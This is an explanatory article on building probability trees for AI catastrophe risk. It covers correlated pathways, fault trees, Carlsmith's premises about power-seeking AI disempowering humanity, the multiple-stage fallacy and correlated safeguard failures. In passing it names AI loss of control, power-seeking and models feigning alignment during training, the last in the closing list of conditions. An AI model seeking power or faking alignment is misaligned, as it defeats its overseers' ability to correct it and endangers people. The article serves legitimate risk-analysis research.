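# Representing correlations between causal pathways in a probabilistic tree of AI risk scenarios

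## Risk trees, conditional probability and three kinds of dependence

A probability tree is a diagram that splits possible futures step by step, with a probability on each branch. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) use such trees to estimate how likely AI is to cause serious harm and to compare the causal pathways that could lead to it. The method comes from engineering. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of tree diagrams to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

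There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency, as nuclear engineers can for pump failures. Many people in the field therefore state a "P(doom)", a personal probability that AI will lead to human extinction, the collapse of civilization or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating it. A tree replaces this single number with probabilities for narrower questions, so two people who disagree about the total can find the branch they disagree on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists further practical uses. Decision-makers can rank scenarios by likelihood and severity. Analysts can see which step AI makes most dangerous, and so where a safeguard would help most. They can also check individual steps against incident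 data or experiments, even when nobody can check the total.

The total can still be wrong. Touzet and colleagues warn that the figures are only as valid as the assumptions behind them, and note that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

### Reading a tree

*Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) defines a probability tree as starting from a single node, the root. Each node stands for a possible state of affairs, and the branches leaving it carry probabilities that sum to one. A node with no branches leaving it is a leaf. A complete path runs from the root to a leaf, and its probability is the product of the probabilities on its branches.

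Touzet and colleagues sketch an example in which a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a highly capable AI model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The scenario then branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defenses detect the resulting attack, and whether an undetected attack compromises critical infrastructure. They give no probabilities for these branches. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers adapt the model with probability 0.5, that defenses then miss the attack with probability 0.2, and that a missed attack compromises infrastructure with probability 0.1.

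| Leaf | Product along the path | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody adapts the model | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Attackers adapt it, defenses detect the attack | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Defenses miss the attack, infrastructure holds | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Defenses miss the attack, infrastructure fails | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.01 |

Exactly one of the four leaves comes true, so their probabilities sum to one. Any event that the tree covers corresponds to a set of leaves, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. In the last two rows, an attack gets past the defenses, so that event has probability 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

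The 0.2 in this tree is the probability that defenses miss the attack, given that attackers have already adapted this model. It may differ a good deal from the rate at which defenses miss phishing in general. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) states the rule that the probability of each event in an accident sequence is conditional on the events before it. If the numbers in the tree follow this rule, multiplying them does not require assuming that the steps are independent.

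Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about a tree with only two splits. The first is whether an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilization occurs. The second is whether humanity ends up in a permanent existential outcome, by which they mean extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Two of the four leaves are existential outcomes, and the total risk is their sum:

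P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

The last term, which is easy to forget, covers outcomes such as a slow transfer of authority to AI systems without any sudden disaster. An analyst who leaves it out has in effect given it probability zero. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula and rightly call it an accounting identity, since it ensures that the terms add up but provides no evidence about the value of any of them. Real risk models often leave out far more than one leaf. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues discussed a few scenarios chosen to represent a vast range of possible ones, and the paper concludes that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk.

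### The vocabulary of dependence

*PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (Calley and Knudsen, 2016), a training course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains a small example that can illustrate most of the definitions. Event A has probability 0.6, event B has probability 0.2, and both happen with probability 0.16.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability with nothing else assumed, which is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen, which is 0.16 for A and B. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B in futures where A happens. It equals the joint probability of A and B divided by the marginal probability of A, which is 0.16 / 0.6, or about 0.27.

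The order of the events in a conditional probability matters. P(A|B) is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, three times as large as P(B|A), although both use the same joint probability of 0.16. On a tree, an analyst calculates a conditional probability by deleting every path on which the condition fails and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining paths so that they sum to one. Genewein and colleagues note that an analyst can condition on an early event to predict a later one, or on a late event to infer what probably came before it.

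Two events are independent if learning whether one happened does not change the probability of the other. Their joint probability is then the product of their marginal probabilities. For A and B, that product would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Their actual joint probability is 0.16, so they are dependent, and learning that either one happened raises the probability of the other.

Correlation describes the direction and strength of a dependence. For two yes-or-no events the usual coefficient takes the gap between the joint probability and the product of the marginals, and scales it:

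correlation = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

For A and B this is 0.04 / 0.196, or about 0.2. The coefficient is zero for independent events and negative when one event makes the other less likely. Its upper limit depends on the marginal probabilities. B is much rarer than A, so even if B never happened without A, the coefficient would reach only about 0.41. A coefficient that looks modest can therefore be close to the maximum possible for those two events.

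Mutually exclusive events, which cannot both happen, are very strongly dependent, because learning that one happened reduces the probability of the other to zero. People sometimes confuse them with independent events. The leaves of a tree are always mutually exclusive, but pathways to harm often are not.

Two events are conditionally independent if they are independent once the state of a third is known. Suppose one bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. If you know it is the 90% coin, the result of the first toss doesn't change the probability of heads on the second, and the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If you don't know which coin it is, each toss has a marginal probability of 0.5 of landing heads, but the probability of two heads is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the tosses were independent. This is because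 a first head makes it more likely that the coin is the 90% one, and so that the second toss will also land heads. The choice of coin is a common cause, meaning a condition that changes the probability of two or more events and so makes them dependent.

The distinction already matters in the two-split tree. Given a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment together equals the product of the chances of avoiding each only if the three outcomes are conditionally independent. Sienicki and Sienicki do not multiply these chances because they expect the outcomes to overlap and to share causes.

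### Fault trees run the other way

In engineering, an "event tree" is a probability tree that starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a failure, the "top event", and works back through its possible causes, then the causes of those, down to events that need no further breakdown. Logic gates connect the levels. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below the gate occur, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them.

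Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built an early fault tree for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- an AI that repeatedly improves itself can in fact reach superintelligence;
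- people build the "seed" AI from which the process starts;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If any one of them is absent, this particular catastrophe does not happen. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, explaining that many of the quantities were highly uncertain and that rigorous estimates would need much more research.

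Probability trees and fault trees look alike and are easy to confuse. The branches leaving a node of a probability tree are alternative outcomes, exactly one of which happens. The lines entering a gate of a fault tree are contributing events, and any number of them may happen together, so their probabilities need not sum to one. With the numbers from the nuclear course, an AND gate over A and B has probability 0.16. An OR gate has probability 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.64, where the subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice. Both results use the joint probability, so anyone drawing a fault tree still has to ask how the events depend on each other.

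Fault trees offer a quick way to spot failures that may share a cause. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that produces the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat a cut set made up of similar events, such as the failure of several identical valves, as a warning sign, because one manufacturing defect could disable all the valves at once, including the backups. Analysts often combine the two diagrams, using a probability tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree to calculate the probability of a difficult branch.

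### Where dependence can sit

"The risks are correlated" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different repair.

Dependence can sit between successive steps of one pathway. Touzet and colleagues report a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that has this shape:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bars in the formula already allow for the dependence, but the estimates put into it can still be wrong. If someone estimates the last factor by thinking about attackers in general, and the attackers who would get this far are unusually skilled, the number on the branch is not the conditional probability the formula requires.

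Pathways that can both occur can also depend on each other. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six catastrophic risks, each from a hazard through an event to its consequences. One map includes the deliberate release of a biological or chemical weapon, and another includes a sudden loss of control over an AI system. Separate maps are a sensible way to look for safeguards, but two of the mapped pathways could occur together. Sienicki and Sienicki name some of the links: competition may weaken safeguards, failures inside organizations may give AI systems wider access, and misuse may involve autonomous systems. They conclude that the pathways are not mutually exclusive and cannot safely be treated as independent. The tree's leaves still exclude one another, because "both pathways occur" has one or more leaves of its own.

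Finally, there can be dependence between our errors in estimating the probabilities of different branches. These errors arise from parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the correct probability for a branch. For example, an analyst who overrates AI developers' safeguards will probably underestimate the probability of every branch where a safeguard might fail. Such errors can be correlated even if the events themselves are independent. They would disappear if we knew the true probabilities, but dependence between steps or between pathways would remain.

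These kinds of dependence are harder to tell apart in practice. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Whether this is a dependence between steps or between errors depends on how the analyst has drawn the tree. If the tree has a branch for "the model is highly capable", the dependence is between steps. If it has no such branch and the analyst is unsure how capable the model will be, the dependence is between errors, because the two estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

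### A race and two incidents

Three events are enough to show these effects. R is an intense race between AI developers. L (loss of control) is a serious incident in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control. M (misuse) is a serious incident in which people misuse AI. All three refer to the same fixed period. The numbers are invented, not forecasts, and are far apart to make the effects easy to see.

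The race has probability P(R) = 0.2 and is a common cause of L and M. Developers in a hurry might test their systems less, which makes L more likely, and spend less on blocking malicious users, which makes M more likely.

| | Probability of this case | Probability of L | Probability of M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race (R) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No race | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Either, both or neither of L and M can occur. They are independent once R is known, just as the two tosses are once you know which coin is being tossed, so the race is their only link. If the race is on, learning of a misuse incident leaves the probability of a loss-of-control incident at 0.8.

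To find the marginal probability of L, multiply along the path through the race and the path without it, then add:

P(L) = P(R) × P(L|R) + P(not R) × P(L|not R) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2

The numbers for M are the same, so P(M) is 0.2 as well.

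## Writing dependence into the branches of the tree

An analyst writes dependence into a probability tree by giving an event different probabilities on branches with different histories. If misuse is more likely in futures where an AI system has already escaped its developer's control, the analyst gives M a higher probability on the branch after L than on the branch after "not L". These probabilities represent the dependence exactly, and the tree needs no other change.

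The marginal probabilities of L and M, 0.2 each, are equally consistent with the two incidents never happening together and with neither ever happening without the other. The probabilities on the later branches distinguish these cases.

### Three trees for two incidents

The "race tree" splits on R, then on L, then on M. The incidents L and M each have probability 0.8 on the race branch and 0.05 on the no-race branch. The "short tree" leaves out the race and splits on L, with probability 0.2, and then on M, with probability 0.65 after L and 0.0875 after "not L". The "flat tree" has the same shape as the short tree, but M has its marginal probability of 0.2 on both branches.

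| Outcome | Race tree, race on | Race tree, no race | Race tree, total | Short tree | Flat tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both L and M | 0.128 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| L only | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| M only | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.008 | 0.722 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The race tree and the short tree agree on every row. The flat tree has the right marginal probabilities but gives the two incidents less than a third of their true joint probability.

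The short tree gives the right answer without a branch for the race because its probabilities already average over whether a race happens. L has probability 0.2, of which 0.16 comes from futures with a race. If L happens, the probability of a race is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, and the probability of M is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65. If L does not happen, the probability of a race drops to 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05, and the probability of M is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875.

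An analyst who fills in the short tree by judgment has to do this averaging in their head, and it is easy to skip. Because the diagram has no branch for a race, "how likely is misuse?" sounds like the same question on both sides, and the analyst enters 0.2 for both.

Many trees can represent the same joint distribution. Genewein and colleagues draw three for a single pair of variables. An analyst who only needs the probability of each outcome can pick whichever tree has the easiest numbers to estimate. The choice matters more for policy. Predicting the effect of a treaty that ended the race requires the race tree, because the short tree has no race branch to change.

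### The multiplication rule and its price

The agreement between the race tree and the short tree is an instance of a general result, the multiplication rule, also called the chain rule. For four events it reads:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C)

To see why it holds, replace each conditional probability with its definition as a ratio of joint probabilities:

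P(A) × P(A and B)/P(A) × P(A and B and C)/P(A and B) × P(A and B and C and D)/P(A and B and C)

Every term cancels except the last numerator, which is the joint probability on the left. The same cancellation works for any number of events and any pattern of them happening or not happening.

It follows that a tree can represent any joint distribution over finitely many events. Put the events in any order. On each branch, write the joint probability of the history up to and including that branch, divided by the joint probability of the history before it. The product along each path then gives back the original distribution. (If a history has probability zero, the numbers after it can be anything.)

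Nobody starts out with a joint distribution for AI incidents, so risk modelers compose one from conditional probabilities. *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions* (2013) observes that people build probabilistic models this way in most practical situations. A modeler who puts numbers on the branches therefore commits to a correlation, even without having thought about it.

Independence enters a tree only when the analyst reuses the same number on branches with different histories. The flat tree is the obvious case, but the race tree also reuses a number, since M has probability 0.8 on the race side whether or not L has happened. This makes L and M conditionally independent given a race, which is right as long as the race is the only link between the incidents. If a loss-of-control incident during a race would also push governments to restrict access to AI, the analyst would lower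 the 0.8 on the branch after "race, L" and leave the other branches as they are.

Causal relations can differ from branch to branch, so misuse can lead to a loss of control in one future and result from it in another. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) points out that this flexibility makes probability trees strictly more general than causal Bayesian networks, which represent causes as arrows between variables.

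The drawback is the number of probabilities required. A full tree of yes-or-no events has one split at the root, two at the next level, then four, doubling at each level. Each split requires one number, because its two branches sum to one. The total for n events is therefore 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 numbers. Six events require 63 and ten require 1,023, whereas n independent events require only n. Switching to another kind of diagram does not help in the general case. *Logarithmic-Time Updates and Queries in Probabilistic Networks* notes that an unrestricted distribution over n variables requires a representation that grows exponentially with n.

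A full joint distribution over ten yes-or-no events requires 1,023 probabilities, more than anyone can estimate carefully, so modelers usually assume some independence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a model that weighs evidence about consciousness through a tree of features and indicators, and assumes that the children of each node are independent given the state of their parent. The model's developers call this assumption unrealistic because many indicators reflect capabilities with a common origin, so treating them as separate evidence counts the same thing twice. They kept the assumption because it makes the model easier to compute, and because the correlations would be much harder to specify and would add parameters that could overfit. They expect the resulting error to be limited, since the overlapping indicators affect the result only through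 parent nodes that they share.

There are two other ways to reduce the number of probabilities in the tree without assuming something the modeler believes is false. One is to look for conditional independence that actually holds. A full tree for R, L and M needs seven probabilities, but the race tree needs only five because L and M are independent given R: the probability of the race, and the probability of each incident with and without the race.

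The other way to reduce the number of probabilities is to stop asking questions once they no longer matter. If developers never build a highly capable AI, there is no need to ask whether it escapes. A chain of n yes-or-no questions that ends at the first "no" needs only n probabilities, each conditional on a "yes" to every earlier question. Six questions therefore need six probabilities instead of the full tree's 63, without assuming independence. But the chain has only one path to catastrophe, so an analyst who takes that path's probability as the total risk assumes that every other future is safe.

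### Pathways that can both happen

Adding the probabilities of leaves gives the right total only if no future belongs to more than one leaf. Suppose someone draws a tree with leaves for "loss of control", "misuse" and "neither", and gives each of the first two its marginal probability of 0.2. Adding these gives a probability of 0.4 for at least one incident, which leaves 0.6 for "neither". But this counts the futures with both incidents twice. Those futures have probability 0.13, so the correct figures are 0.27 and 0.73.

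A tree that treats the pathways as mutually exclusive cannot show that a race makes both incidents more likely, because probabilities at a split sum to one and raising one forces the others down. Three sound methods can handle the overlap.

The simplest method is to give "both" its own leaf, as the short tree already does alongside "L only", "M only" and "neither". This keeps all the information and lets the analyst record that two incidents together might do more damage than they would separately. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added pathway, so five pathways have 32.

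The tree can also split on which incident happens first. This suits cases where the first incident changes the conditions for the second, for example by prompting new laws, but it requires a judgment about timing. If each order is equally likely when both incidents happen, "L first" has probability 0.07 + 0.065 = 0.135, and so does "M first". The probability that misuse follows "L first" is then 0.065 / 0.135, or about 0.48. Using P(M|L) = 0.65 on that branch would be a mistake, because P(M|L) also counts futures in which the misuse came before the loss of control. With 0.65 on both sides, the tree would give the two incidents a joint probability of about 0.18 instead of the correct 0.13.

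Finally, an analyst can sort futures by which pathway contributes most of the danger. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describe a tree that does this, which they drew up in a project at AI Safety Camp 2026. The user chooses an event, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. There are four splits:

- whether AI makes the event more likely;
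- if so, whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several;
- if from a single AI, whether it has an internal model of the danger it is causing;
- if it has one, whether it expects the danger to occur.

The splits produce five kinds of world. The user gives a probability for each split and a probability of catastrophe in each kind of world, nine numbers in all.

The phrase "most of the danger" makes the kinds of world mutually exclusive. If a single AI and a group of AIs are both dangerous, the world is classified under whichever is worse, so the total counts nothing twice. The tree is also small enough for two people to fill in and compare. The website calculates how far one person's total would move if they adopted the other's number at one node. In Herrington and colleagues' example, raising the probability of catastrophe in worlds with several dangerous AIs from 10% to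 15% raises the total by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that the person gave such worlds a probability of 44% (0.44 × 5 = 2.2).

But the 44% is only the probability that several AIs contribute most of the danger, not that they contribute any of it. The tree gives no probability that both a single AI and several AIs are serious sources of danger, so it can't show how much danger would remain after a safeguard against one of them. Herrington and colleagues also say that the first split is difficult to define precisely and that they debated it repeatedly. Even in hindsight, it would be hard to settle whether a single AI had supplied 45% or 55% of the danger.

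Readers who commented on the post complained instead that the tree leaves out the causes they care about. They wanted it to cover how fast AI capabilities will grow, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will act. One wrote that their estimate depended most on whether a strong treaty would ban development and on how hard alignment is.

These omissions do not make the total wrong, just as leaving out the race does not make the short tree wrong, but they leave more work to the user. Someone who is unsure whether alignment is easy or hard has to average over both possibilities in each of the five kinds of world, with weights that may differ from one kind to another. The comparison feature needs care for the same reason. It changes one number and holds the other eight fixed, but someone who decides that worlds with several AIs are more dangerous because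 alignment is hard should also revise the numbers for a single AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The notation can also omit the conditions altogether. A participant in the same AI Safety Camp project built a separate tool, described in *are we locked into p doom*, that multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions in the world are changeable, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that things then get worse faster than society can correct them. An AI with that much power is presumably harder to correct, so the last factor ought to be the probability given such an AI. The formula has no conditional bars to show this, and a user who instead enters a general impression of society's ability to correct problems will get a different answer.

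In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) states what each premise's probability is conditional on. The report estimates the probability that, by 2070, misaligned "APS" systems seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that this estimate is much too low and gives quick figures of his own for the same premises.

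| Premise, given that all earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 90% |
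| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. Soares's is about 69%. Survey respondents have since estimated probabilities for much the same steps.

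The product does not assume independence, and there is good evidence that Carlsmith did condition. He explains his 65% for premise 4 by saying that the probability goes up a lot once premises 2 and 3 are true. An appendix contains a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, which leaves out the premise about incentives. There, his figure for the difficulty of alignment falls from 40% to 35%, because it now has to cover futures without strong incentives. The two figures together imply a third:

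0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35, so x = 0.15

He gives the alignment premise a 40% chance of being true if incentives are strong, but only 15% if they are not. If he had treated the two premises as independent, he would have used 40% in both cases.

Carlsmith nevertheless warns that people may find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The product may also depend on how many premises the argument has, since people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. And a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

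### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known criticism of this way of estimating is Yudkowsky's *the multiple stage fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied about 75%.

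Yudkowsky identifies three errors. First, people multiply probabilities that are not properly conditional, or they know they should condition but do not update far enough when the earlier successes are only imaginary. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities for each stage, so anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, turned out to be unnecessary because Trump had already won enough delegates.

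The Silver case is weaker evidence than it looks. The markets' 75% in late March reflected how well Trump had done in the early contests, whereas Silver's 25% reflected only that he had passed four stages. The case is also a single election, chosen because the forecast failed.

A discussion of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, shows the mechanism better. Yudkowsky cited Jeff Kaufman's long multiplication of the chances that cryonics works as an egregious example. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter pointed out that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person gets frozen and stays frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful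 industry, which would also improve the odds at most of the later steps. It is very hard to carry such an explanation through around 30 steps. The industry's success is a common cause, as the race is for L and M, but it does not appear in the list of stages.

Soares makes the same argument against Carlsmith. A future that passes the first few stages probably contains "some underlying force driving a correlation between all the stages", so the later probabilities should be close to one. He also notes that if people choose a reasonably uncertain number at each step, six steps will pull the overall probability toward 1 in 64 and three steps toward 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

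The objection is stronger for some premises than for others. Premise 1 has no earlier premises to condition on, so the gap between 65% and 85% is simply a disagreement about how soon such AI will arrive. For premise 2, the main problem is that the stage is optional, as Carlsmith's own example of scientific curiosity shows.

On premise 3, Soares and Carlsmith mainly disagree about the world. Soares thinks people are unlikely to solve alignment in time. Carlsmith sees little connection between how easy alignment is and how soon AI arrives. If he is right, learning that the earlier premises are true should not change the probability of premise 3 much.

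The objection is strongest for premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. If premise 4 is true anyway, people did not respond well enough, which is a reason to expect less of them at premise 5, where part of his remaining hope is that the world "gets its act together". Soares adds a technical argument. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so most futures in which premise 4 is true would also make premise 5 true. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a greater correlation. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

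Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's totals comes from premises 3 and 5. Putting Soares's figures for those two premises into Carlsmith's chain raises its total from 5% to 27%. Premise 6 adds little to the gap, since both give it at least 95%. The multiple-stage fallacy is a plausible explanation for their difference on premise 5 but a poor one for premise 3, so it accounts for only part of the disagreement.

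The evidence that the number of stages lowered Carlsmith's answer is also mixed. His three-premise version gives about 5% too, although the pull toward middling numbers should have made the answer higher with fewer premises. But he tried to make the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence. Soares made no such adjustment and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, which he took as a sign that he had not conditioned far enough either.

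Carlsmith's main reply is that using fewer premises has a bias of its own. Compressing an argument, or forecasting its conclusion directly, can hide that several separate things all have to happen. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks an analyst should split an argument where it really divides, and should turn any factor that drives the correlation into a premise. For AI, he suggests a fast takeoff in capabilities and general civilizational incompetence as candidates.

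Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the equation is false, and locates the real mistakes in treating optional stages as required and in conditioning badly. The post shows how much bad conditioning can matter, using a claim whose correct probability is 0.9 and dividing it into 24 steps. Assigning each step a cautious-sounding 0.95 gives a total of 0.29. To get back to 0.9, the steps would have to average about 0.996, which few people would write down unless they saw that the earlier steps had made the later ones nearly certain.

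Saying that a number is conditional does not make it so. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, after giving humanity five chances to avoid it:

- nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training aligns them (70%);
- better methods align them if ordinary training does not (70%);
- people see the danger in a near miss and shut the AI down (60%);
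- the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

He knew of the fallacy and wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that stating this is not enough, and objected in particular to his taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general impression that ignores the details of the case. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than expected, and better methods should look less promising than before. The second of his two 70% figures may already allow for that, if he would otherwise have put it at, say, 85%, but a reader can't tell because he gives no figure for comparison. Carlsmith's 40% and 35% are more convincing because a reader can see how much one premise changes the probability of another.

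As a further check, Soares proposes writing the good outcome as a chain too. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent and careful about it (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He stresses that these are not his own numbers, and Carlsmith objects that survival does not require all three. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, listing many alternative routes to an outcome has the opposite bias and pushes the estimate up.

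The probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to sum to one. Carlsmith's chain gives 5% for catastrophe and Soares's illustration gives 22.5% for survival, which leaves 72.5% on neither path. Each chain in effect counts every future off its own path as the opposite outcome. To find out how the futures on neither path end, an analyst has to draw the branches that both chains omit.

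## What happens when branches are treated as independent

When two incidents share a cause, treating them as independent understates the probability that both occur and overstates the probability that at least one does. The flat tree, which ignores the race between developers, puts the probability of both L (loss of control) and M (misuse) occurring at 4% instead of 13%, and the probability of at least one occurring at 36% instead of 27%. Whether independence is a cautious assumption therefore depends on which probability is being estimated.

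The formula behind an OR gate connects the two errors:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The probability of at least one of L and M is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.13 = 0.27. Treating them as independent changes this to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. As long as the marginal probabilities stay the same, an analyst who underestimates the probability of both will overestimate the probability of at least one by the same amount, which here is nine percentage points.

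The expected number of incidents is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in both the race tree and the flat tree, but fewer futures in the race tree contain an incident.

### Four incidents with the same cause

The errors grow with the number of events. Add two more kinds of serious incident to the example, such as the theft of a developer's most capable model and a large accident caused by a faulty AI system. Each has probability 0.8 in a race and 0.05 without one, like L and M, and the race is again the only link between them. Then:

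P(all four) = 0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.082

P(none) = 0.2 × 0.2⁴ + 0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.652

The probability of at least one incident is 1 − 0.652, or about 35%. If the incidents were independent, the probability of all four would be 0.2⁴ = 0.16%, and the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

| Number of incidents | Race as common cause | Independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65.2% | 41.0% |
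| 1 | 14.2% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 0.16% |

Assuming independence understates the probability that all the incidents happen by a factor of about 3 with two incidents, 13 with three and 51 with four. Once three incidents have happened, a race is almost certainly under way, so the fourth has a probability of about 0.8. An analyst who assumes independence would still estimate it at 0.2.

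The error can be small for questions between "all" and "at least one". The probability of two or more incidents is 20.6% with the race and 18.1% under independence. These figures are close by coincidence, so they aren't evidence that the independent model is sound. The same model badly underestimates the probability of three or more incidents, giving 2.7% instead of 16.4%.

### Stacked safeguards

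When protections are layered, harm gets through only if all of them fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections a good deal although none of them works every time. Most of the benefit depends on the layers failing independently.

Suppose the four events in the table are failures of four safeguards, and a race makes each failure more likely because hurried developers skimp on all of them. Each safeguard fails 20% of the time overall. An analyst who simply multiplies these probabilities will expect all four to fail in one future out of 625, but the correct figure is about one in 12. Adding more safeguards of the same kind reduces this risk slowly. With ten, the probability that all fail is still 2.1%, compared with one in ten million if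 the failures were independent.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

To see where real alignment techniques might fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

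- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways.

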